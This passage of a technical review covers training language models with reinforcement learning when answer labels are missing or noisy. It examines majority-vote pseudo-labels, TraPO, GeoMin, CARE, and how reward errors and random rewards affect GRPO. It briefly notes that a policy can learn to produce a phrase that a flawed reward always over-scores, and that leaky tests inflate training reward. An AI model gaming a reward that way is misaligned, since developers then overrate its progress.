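*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on a test's questions without the answers. The policy generates 64 rollouts for each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. A program then compares 32 of the rollouts with the pseudo-label, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the policy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. On MATH-500, the policy improved almost as fast as one trained on the same questions with the real answers.

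When training on AIME 2024 began, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, which implies that about 87% of the rewards were right even on questions with a wrong pseudo-label. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and twenty rollouts contain the answer 12 three times, 7 once, and sixteen other wrong answers. 12 is the most common answer, so it becomes the pseudo-label. The three rollouts that end in 12 wrongly get a reward of 1, and the one that ends in 7 wrongly gets 0. The other sixteen get 0, as they would have with an answer key, so 80% of the rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happens when wrong answers are scattered, and the untrained policy's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers.

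These figures overstate how good the rewards are. In the example, GRPO gives the three rollouts ending in 12 an advantage of +2.38 and all the others, including the correct one, −0.42, so the update reinforces only wrong rollouts. With an answer key, the correct rollout would have received +4.36. The untrained policy answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, so a rule that gave every rollout a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, but the policy would have learned nothing from it. The vote was right on 37% of the questions, nearly three times the accuracy of a single attempt, and the useful signal comes from those questions.

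Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, which suggests that it often failed for non-mathematical reasons, such as not finishing its answer. Training on the easiest problems raised its accuracy on them to 71.2% and cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Its accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only 16.8 points.

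Lucky hits also require many possible wrong answers. On GPQA, where each question has four options, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the other five models in the main experiments gained less on it than on any of the three mathematics tests. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge that voting cannot supply, so the number of options may not be the only reason for the weaker results.

When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong majority vote makes the reward for every answer wrong. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) faces this problem because it trains a policy to judge whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The policy breaks the claim into smaller questions and answers them before giving a verdict, and seven separate rewards score the result. For claims without a gold label, the method drops the reward for the verdict itself and uses the majority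 verdict only in rewards for the questions and answers. One of these rewards checks whether a judge can reach the majority verdict from the policy's answers alone. Four of the seven rewards need no label. With labels for 10% of the claims, the method still outperformed the paper's baselines.

### Why the gains reverse

Majority voting rewards agreement, and a policy can increase agreement without becoming more accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, several of whom had worked on TTRL, derived what happens to a single question. Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training continued until it had fully adapted to the current vote, p would become

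p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.4, the new probability is 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and then 0.93. Real updates are smaller but move p in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, p approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

This seems to conflict with TTRL, where one policy's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote. But the derivation covers one question at a time and assumes that the vote never changes, while training on one question also affects answers to others. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 questions, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. The policy's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. In another test, they trained it on single questions for which the highest-rewarded rollout was usually wrong,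 and it still learned to solve two questions it had not trained on.

Over longer runs, errors in the inferred labels degrade the policy. On DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first matched training with gold rewards. Then agreement among the rollouts kept rising while reward accuracy and the policy's test scores fell. A study by He and colleagues varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually declined in nearly every combination. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Performance declined slowly with voting and with one measure of confidence. Rewarding the total probability of a rollout made the policy write very short answers, and rewarding certainty about each token made it repeat itself.

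In a complete collapse, all rollouts give the same wrong answer, so every reward is wrong and no lucky hits remain. He et al. count the training steps until fewer than 1% of rewards are right and use this count to predict which models will gain most from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, the prediction worked well and used less than a fifth of the tokens needed for full training runs. Checking whether a reward is right requires gold labels, although the paper describes the measure as needing none.

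In runs of 600 steps, policies trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. The policy trained on 512 questions had moved about twice as far from the starting model as the one trained on 32. When He et al. trained on 32 questions chosen so that almost every vote was wrong, scores on two competition tests still improved, so some of the early gain cannot depend on correct pseudo-labels. Voting is therefore reasonable for a short run on a few dozen questions, such as the 30 in AIME 2024, but a poor replacement for real labels on a large training set.

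*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) divides the error of a majority vote into two parts. One comes from sampling too few rollouts and shrinks as the number grows. The other remains even with unlimited rollouts, because the policy's most probable answer is wrong, and it generally cannot be detected without outside supervision. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong and uses negative labels to rule out some other answers, which helps when the vote is close but not when the policy is confidently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, which adds outside evidence and is meant to keep a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in every round. Gold labels for some of the questions are another source of outside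 evidence.

### Comparing how questions are learned

Simply combining gold labels with majority voting achieves little. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled mathematics questions, and the model averaged 39.4% on six benchmarks. When they added 3,000 unlabelled questions with majority-vote rewards, the average was 39.2%. Their method, TraPO, uses the labelled questions to estimate which votes are reliable.

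TraPO tracks how results on each question change during training. In each pass through the data, it records the share of rollouts that match the answer key for a labelled question, or the majority answer for an unlabelled one. These shares form the question's trajectory. During a warm-up period, TraPO collects trajectories for all questions but updates the policy only on labelled ones. It then uses cosine similarity to compare each unlabelled trajectory with the average of a trusted set, which starts with the labelled trajectories. The most similar questions, and any others above a fixed similarity threshold, join the training with their majority answers as pseudo-labels, and their trajectories join the trusted set. The rest do not affect the policy until their trajectories qualify.

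Suppose the average trusted trajectory is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6. An unlabelled question whose majority share goes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 has a similarity of 0.997, and one that goes 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 has a similarity of 0.73. But cosine similarity compares the shapes of trajectories and ignores their scale. A wrong answer whose share grows from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 therefore has a similarity of 1, higher than the 0.93 for a question the policy has already mastered, with a steady share of 0.9. He and colleagues observed wrong answers steadily gaining votes in collapsing policies, and TraPO can misclassify this pattern as learning.

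Even so, the selection worked well in the original experiments. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions, the policy averaged 42.6%, compared with 43.1% when all 4,000 had gold labels. TraPO recovered 86% of the loss from the missing labels. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

Yang and colleagues emphasise a larger TraPO run with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, which reached 45.6%, against 45.5% for a policy trained on 45,000 labelled ones. TraPO scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% to 25.1%) and on AMC, another set of competition problems (60.0% to 62.0%), although they write that it won on all benchmarks. The comparison is also less impressive than it sounds, because training on the 4,000 labels alone gave 43.1%, and another 41,000 labels added only 2.4 points on these benchmarks.

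### Comparing the policy's internal representations

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that TraPO leaves most of the useful data unused. The test used Qwen3-8B-Base, with labels for 10% of a set of hard mathematics questions. Of the pseudo-labels TraPO accepted, 81.8% were correct, but it accepted only 12.3% of the correct pseudo-labels available. The average trajectory of the labelled questions rises smoothly, while results on any single question fluctuate, so TraPO rejects many questions that the policy is learning properly.

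GeoMin looks at the numbers inside the policy instead. At each layer of the network, it takes the list of numbers for a rollout's last token and scales it to length 1, which leaves only a direction, z. Using labelled rollouts, it fits one distribution to the directions of correct rollouts and another to those of incorrect ones. Each has the form

f(z) = C(κ) · e^(κ μ·z)

where μ is the average direction, κ measures how tightly the directions cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A new rollout gets a number for how much better its direction fits the correct group than the incorrect one.

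For an unlabelled question, GeoMin takes the majority vote as a pseudo-label and checks it against the rollouts' numbers. It adds the numbers of the rollouts that agree with the vote, subtracts those of the rollouts that disagree, and divides the result by how many rollouts there are. If two rollouts agree, with +2 and +1, and a third disagrees, with −1, the score is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.33, which supports the vote. If the two that agree had −1 and −2 and the third had +2, the score would be −1.67, and the pseudo-label would probably be wrong. GeoMin then fits two bell curves to the scores of all unlabelled questions in the batch and keeps the questions that are more likely to belong to the curve with the higher mean.

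In an untrained model, the directions of correct and incorrect rollouts overlap too much for this to work. GeoMin therefore first trains on labelled questions only. When an incorrect rollout looks more correct than a correct one for the same question, GeoMin triples the advantages for that question, which separates the two directions faster. After this stage, 89.5% of the pseudo-labels it accepted were correct, and it found 88.5% of the correct ones.

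The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three broader tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Gold labels | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | none | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Majority voting plus labels | 10% | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin, first stage only | 10% | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9 | 69.5 |
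| Gold rewards for everything | 100% | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin beat full supervision in mathematics with a tenth of the labels, a result Zhu and colleagues highlight. But its first stage, which uses no unlabelled questions, came within half a point of full supervision. The unlabelled questions added 1.7 points, less than half of GeoMin's lead over TraPO. The fully supervised policy also trained without the extra weight on confusing questions, so comparing it with GeoMin does not show that pseudo-labels are better than gold ones. GeoMin's mathematics average still rose with more labels, from 44.2% with 1% of the labels to 46.9% with 5% and 48.4% with 20%.

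### Choosing which questions to label

TraPO and GeoMin start from a labelled set chosen in advance. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the policy attempt the questions first and then choose which ones to label. They first confirmed that wrong majority votes cause training to collapse. When they used the answer key to remove every question with a wrong majority vote, training became stable.

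Some wrong votes do more damage than others. Wang and colleagues measure the damage by computing the advantages of a question's rollouts twice, once from the vote and once from the real answer, and taking the distance between the two lists. They call this the Corrective Advantage Gap:

gap = √[(A_1 − Ã_1)² + … + (A_G − Ã_G)²]

where A_i is the advantage of rollout i under the real answer, Ã_i is its advantage under the vote, and G is the number of rollouts. If the vote is right, the gap is 0 and a label would add nothing. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, two are right, and two give other wrong answers. The vote produces advantages of +1 and −1, the real answer produces +1.73 and −0.58, and the gap is 5.02. If none of the eight is right, the real advantages are all 0 and the gap is only 2.83. A label is therefore worth most when the policy sometimes finds the right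 answer but a wrong one outvotes it.

Calculating the gap requires the gold label, so the practical method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. Two small networks take as input the policy's internal representations, the lengths of the rollouts and the distribution of answers. One network estimates the probability that the vote is right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimated probabilities, typically for a quarter of the questions, and multiplies their advantages by those probabilities. For the remaining questions, the other network estimates how many of the outvoted rollouts are correct, which determines the gap. CARE requests gold labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of each batch, and drops the others. Each new label also helps train both networks.

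The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 models of three sizes, and on logic puzzles for the smallest model. All the methods with a 20% budget except CARE use majority votes for every question they do not label.

| Source of rewards | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 1.7B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 3.6 |
| 20% labels, random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 6.4 |
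| 20% labels, most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 4.1 |
| 20% labels, largest true gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| CARE, 20% labels | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 21.0 |
| Gold rewards for everything | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 20.9 |

Training still collapsed when real labels were given to a random fifth of the questions or to the questions on which the policy was least certain. A divided vote does not reliably identify the questions that need real labels, because the most harmful pseudo-labels can come from questions on which the policy is confident. Labelling the questions with the largest true gaps largely prevented collapse, but it required knowing all the answers in advance and did not raise the smallest model's mathematics score.

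CARE outperformed even this ideal choice of labels, so dropping doubtful votes must help in addition to choosing which questions to label. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods on only their gold-labelled questions, all of them did better than with the votes included, though CARE still beat most of these versions. On the logic puzzles, the 1.7-billion-parameter model used no pseudo-labels and matched full supervision with well-chosen gold labels alone. A developer with labels for a fifth of the questions should therefore try training on those alone before adding inferred ones.

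CARE's label budget is also larger than it may appear, because it applies to each batch. The mathematics runs went through the data twice, so up to 40% of the questions could have received a label. Someone must also supply these labels during training. This takes no time for a benchmark with a hidden answer key, but waiting for a physician or a lawyer would leave expensive processors idle.

If the questions to label are chosen before training, training doesn't have to wait for labels. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes PivotTrace, a method that estimates the policy's uncertainty about each question from attention patterns in its reasoning. It uses a few labelled questions to determine how this estimate relates to accuracy. It then discards the questions the policy has probably mastered, sends the most uncertain ones to annotators, and uses pseudo-labels for the rest. With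 29.3% of the original questions labelled and 42.1% discarded, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.5% in mathematics, 0.3 points more than with gold rewards for the full set.

### Matching the method to the task

DE-Venus is a software framework that combines such methods in one pipeline. Before training, it selects which questions to label, which to leave unlabelled and which to drop. During training, it constructs rewards for the unlabelled questions and re-evaluates them as evidence accumulates. This re-evaluation can replace a pseudo-label or multiply the advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. Plain voting gives every question a weight of 1, while TraPO and GeoMin give the questions they reject a weight of 0. The framework also includes a revised TraPO, which accepts a pseudo-label only if its share of the rollouts is high and has been growing, and the answer has stayed the same for some time.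 Requiring a high share removes one weakness of cosine similarity, but a stable and popular wrong answer would still pass.

One test of DE-Venus involved predicting which range a customer's credit limit should fall into. The developers had 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and they reported accuracy relative to training on the labelled examples alone, which they set to 100. Adding the unlabelled examples lowered the score to 97 with either majority voting or rewards for confidence, but raised it to 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin. The company withheld the actual accuracies, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge, but the methods rank in the same order as they do in mathematics. The task also has few possible answers, and neighbouring ranges are easy to confuse, which leaves little room for correct guesses by luck.

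The methods fail under different conditions. Voting works only if the policy's most common answer is right on a good share of the questions, and training has to stop before it starts to increase agreement among answers instead of accuracy. TraPO needs several passes through the data before a trajectory is informative, so it suits small datasets better than a stream of new questions. Its labelled and unlabelled questions can cover different subjects. With 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other fields, it reached 56.9% on the three general benchmarks, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 had labels.

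GeoMin depends on correct rollouts having similar directions in labelled and unlabelled questions. In its main experiments, both kinds of question came from the same mathematics dataset, which is the easiest case. A developer with labelled algebra questions and unlabelled law questions could not assume that the same directions indicate correct reasoning in both. GeoMin also needs a longer first stage when a model's representations separate correct from incorrect rollouts poorly. CARE has a similar problem with small models. Its networks judged votes less accurately with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and Wang and colleagues had to reduce the share of trusted votes in mathematics from 25% to 10%.

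All of these methods also need answers that a program can compare to find a majority. Two correct essays or two working programs rarely match word for word, so voting cannot supply a pseudo-label for them.

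## What wrong rewards do to training

MemReward's network mislabels about one rollout in seven, and majority votes are often wrong, yet policies trained on such rewards sometimes perform nearly as well as those trained on gold rewards. The harm from an error depends partly on whether the policy can learn to cause it. If a certain phrase always earns too high a reward, the policy can learn to write that phrase, which a later section covers. Other errors are random or specific to particular questions, so the policy cannot exploit them, and their effect on training is easier to predict.

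### One wrong reward among eight

In the earlier example of eight rollouts, two were right and six were wrong. With correct rewards, each right rollout had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the reward model also accepts one wrong rollout, three rewards are 1, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. All three rewarded rollouts now get (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and the other five get −0.77. The update reinforces the accepted wrong rollout as strongly as each right one, and the right ones less than before.

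A false negative does less damage here. If the reward model rejects one of the two right rollouts, that rollout gets −0.38 and the other gets +2.65, so the update still favours right answers overall. When six of the eight rollouts are right, a false negative does more damage than a false positive. A false negative then gives a right rollout −1.29, while a false positive leaves only one wrong rollout unrewarded, and that rollout gets −2.65.

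Errors can also create a signal where there should be none. If all eight rollouts are wrong, correct rewards produce no update. A false positive on one of them gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

### How errors scale the learning signal

Training averages over thousands of groups, so random errors partly cancel out. A right rollout receives a reward of 1 unless it is a false negative, so its average reward is 1 minus the false negative rate. A wrong rollout receives 1 only when it is a false positive, so its average reward is the false positive rate. The difference is

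J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Youden's index, J, is the fraction of right answers that get rewarded minus the fraction of wrong answers that get rewarded. With perfect rewards, J is 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so only this difference can train the policy to prefer right answers.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If a quarter of the rollouts are right, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20%, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average reward is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, so σ is about 0.447 and the gap is 1.57. With perfect rewards, right rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58, a gap of 2.31.

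From this gap, Rad and colleagues derive how the policy changes on a single question. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness and the policy drifts. If J is below zero, the reward model favours wrong answers and training makes them more common. The change is slow when p is close to 0 or 1. A policy that never produces a right answer cannot learn one, however accurate the rewards are.

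To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped the test results at random. The untrained policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the percentage solved after two passes through the data.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6 |
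| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 |

The policy still improved when the tests rejected 70% of right programs, but a J only slightly below zero destroyed almost all of its ability. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, probably because the policy's success rate was low. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the expected gap in groups of eight is about 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. A policy that was usually right would show the opposite pattern.

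### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

The equation implies that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5, so a developer could compensate for poor rewards with more computation. But their analysis suggests that noise slows learning by more than this late in training. Without false negatives, the remaining errors fall with the inverse square of training time, so halving them takes about 1.4 times as many total steps, compared with twice as many when there are false negatives. Their runs were too short to show whether the policies trained on noisy rewards would have caught up.

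Other evidence suggests that they often would not. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two small Qwen models on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives and varying the number of rollouts per question. The loss in accuracy persisted even with much more computation.

One possible reason is the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference model. Training settles where this penalty balances the rewards' push towards right answers, and noise weakens only that push. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy then settles at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts. By its formula, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy with a penalty weight of 1 ends at about 68% with perfect rewards and about 50% with the 10% and 20% error rates above. But a weight of 1 is very high. With the weight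 of 0.001 that Luo and colleagues used for MemReward, the formula puts both policies close to 100%, so the penalty cannot explain every loss.

The theory also leaves out differences between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4, a value at which the equation predicts only slower learning.

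### How much MemReward's predictions contribute

Luo and colleagues do not report J for MemReward, but it can be calculated from their validation figures for the 3-billion-parameter model. Those figures imply that about 24% of the rollouts were right. By this report's calculation, the false positive rate was about 9% and J was about 0.6. The table compares MemReward with three scorers whose error rates Gupta and Joshi list. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

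| Source of rewards | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| MemReward's network | 9% | 30% | 0.62 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The same calculation gives a J of about 0.71 on GSM8K, 0.46 on MMLU and 0.29 on the HumanEval+ programming tasks, which fits the larger gains in mathematics. But these values are probably too high, because they pool rollouts from different questions, while GRPO depends on J among rollouts for the same question. A network that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would have a positive J over the whole dataset, but the policy would learn nothing from its rewards.

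Luo and colleagues also ran a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in which they flipped each predicted reward with a fixed probability and left the gold rewards unchanged. Flipping a share s of the predictions multiplies J by 1 − 2s. The values of J below are approximate because they start from the larger model's 0.6.

| Predictions flipped | Approximate J | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 68.10 |
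| 30% | 0.25 | 67.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 67.09 |
| 70% | −0.25 | 58.10 |
| 90% | −0.5 | 47.10 |

Flipping half of the predictions makes each predicted reward effectively random, but the score falls by only about one point, less than the typical variation between runs. A policy trained only on the gold labels, which cover 20% of the questions, scored 62.72. Random rewards on the other 80% therefore kept 4.37 of MemReward's 5.38-point gain over that policy, or 81%. On this model, most of the gain apparently did not come from the content of the predictions.

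Luo and colleagues give two reasons for the robustness: the gold rewards anchor the policy, and comparing eight rollouts limits the influence of isolated mistakes as long as the predictions remain informative. Neither reason explains the coin-toss result, because predictions at 50% are not informative, and the policy trained on labels alone had the same gold rewards but scored more than four points lower.

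Repetition may explain part of the difference. Training drew 128 questions per step for 410 steps, so the policy with only the labelled questions trained on each of its 1,108 questions about 47 times, while MemReward's policy trained on each of its 5,546 about nine times. This much repetition could cause overfitting, although Luo and colleagues limited this by using validation questions to choose the best version of the model.

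Another of their baselines happens to test this explanation. It predicts rewards by a vote among the nearest labelled questions, so every rollout for an unlabelled question apparently gets the same reward. GRPO would then learn only from the labelled questions, which the policy sees about nine times each. The baseline scored 64.49, 1.77 points more than with 47 repetitions. Coin tosses added another 2.60 points, which repetition does not explain.

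### Gains from random rewards

Other researchers have also found that random rewards can improve a policy. In the best-known case, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

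"Spurious Rewards" attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change the policy. Clipping cuts off some changes and not others, so the effects of random rewards do not cancel out exactly, and the remainder strengthens habits the model already has. This Qwen model's habits include reasoning in the style of program code, which helps with mathematics.

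A second group suspects that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. It also reports gains on models other than Qwen and attributes them to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

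Random rewards do not help everywhere. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, rewards with a J of zero improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points. Random answer keys are worse than random rewards. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the answers to mathematics problems with random numbers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. Almost every rollout gets 0 with such a key, but if one of 16 rollouts happens to match it, that rollout's advantage is +3.87.

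MemReward's coin-toss result also comes from a Qwen model, and its test sets include the older mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Clipping is an unlikely cause because the published settings imply a single update per batch. The policy has not yet changed when the algorithm computes that update, so there is nothing to clip. Contamination remains possible, but Luo and colleagues report only overall scores for the flipping test, so it is unclear which subjects improved. MemReward also helped two Llama models, but they did not run the test on those. An evaluation of a reward predictor should compare a policy trained on its predictions with one trained on coin tosses, because a comparison with gold labels alone can credit the predictor with gains it did not cause.

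### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They inverted every test result for a random share of the groups of programs, so the worst program in each of those groups looked like the best. With correct results, the policy's average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.890. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses at 30% and below. At 20%, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

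Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 30% of groups, a correct rollout that should get an advantage of +1.73 instead gets an average of 0.4 × 1.73, or +0.69, so the training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. The inversion was also redrawn at random each time a question came up, so a later pass could undo an earlier mistake.

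The same error rate did more harm when Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards of individual rollouts independently. At 10%, the best validation reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.905 to 0.866 for GLM4-9B, although they ran this test only once or twice per model. One explanation is that independent errors disrupt groups the policy has already solved. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, inverting every reward leaves the rewards equal and the update unaffected, but inverting just one gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65. With a 10% chance of error per rollout, 57% of solved groups would contain at least one error, and solved groups become more common as the policy improves. MemReward's network scores each rollout separately, so its errors can do this kind of damage.

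Zhu and Kang studied wrong answer keys instead of random flips. They started with a dataset from the researchers who had found gains from random rewards, who had used wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the key and reported that training on them performed within 5% of training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key and found that at least 16.4% of its answers were right. These had been mislabeled because some problems have several valid answers and the checker had missed equivalent forms.

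With the right answers removed, the policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting any answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and clean labels, the average drop in score across several benchmarks grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with all labels wrong.

Random flips give every question the same J, while a wrong key affects one question every time it appears. Suppose that, of eight rollouts on such a question, two are right, three give the wrong answer in the key and three give other wrong answers. The three that match the key get advantages of +1.29, and the two right ones get −0.77. All the right rollouts are false negatives and half of the wrong ones are false positives, so J for this question is −0.5. Further passes repeat the error, and clean labels on other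 questions do not cancel it.

If the policy never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, every rollout gets 0 and the question has no effect on training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the general point that a label influences training only if the policy can produce rollouts that match it. Zhu and Kang's labels were harmful because they were the policy's own mistakes, and the policy received 149% more reward on the wrong key than on the clean one. Still, a negative J on every training question did not make the policy fail on the test, presumably because learning a wrong answer to one problem has little effect on others, while a habit such as boxing the answer carries over.

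The findings are therefore compatible, and at low error rates the measured effects are also similar in size. Plesner and colleagues tested random errors, mostly at rates up to 30%, while Zhu and Kang's largest losses come from persistent errors in most or all of the labels. Majority-vote pseudo-labels resemble these persistent errors because they too are often the wrong answers that the policy gives most frequently.

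Human errors in answer keys also recur on every pass through the training data. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

Weak software tests seem to do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies with test suites that accepted some wrong programs, and the share of these wrongly accepted programs did not grow. Gupta and Joshi report that the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. A developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the policy's progress.

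Reward models make errors that are neither fully random nor fixed to a question. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones, and the policy trained with it declined after an early peak. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that J may not predict the outcome when errors follow a pattern like this.

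### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, the training algorithm can compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do it. The backward correction replaces each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

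With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted rollout gets 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct rollout then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and an incorrect one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. These are exactly the averages a perfect verifier would give. The individual rewards are noisier, however, because dividing by J magnifies every error, by a factor of ten when J is 0.1.

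The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights accepted and rejected rollouts so that the average update has the right direction, though not the right size. With a false negative rate of 20%, the weights can be +0.2 for accepted rollouts and −0.8 for rejected ones. A correct rollout then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the false positive rate is 10%, an incorrect rollout has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so the update makes wrong answers less likely. The weights never exceed 1 in size, which helps to explain why Cai and colleagues found this version more stable under heavy noise. They estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected rollouts.

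The backward correction scales and shifts all rewards for a question by the same amounts, so GRPO's normalisation would undo it if applied afterwards. Gupta and Joshi note that both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalisation. If J is the same for all questions, dividing by it then mainly makes the updates larger relative to the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

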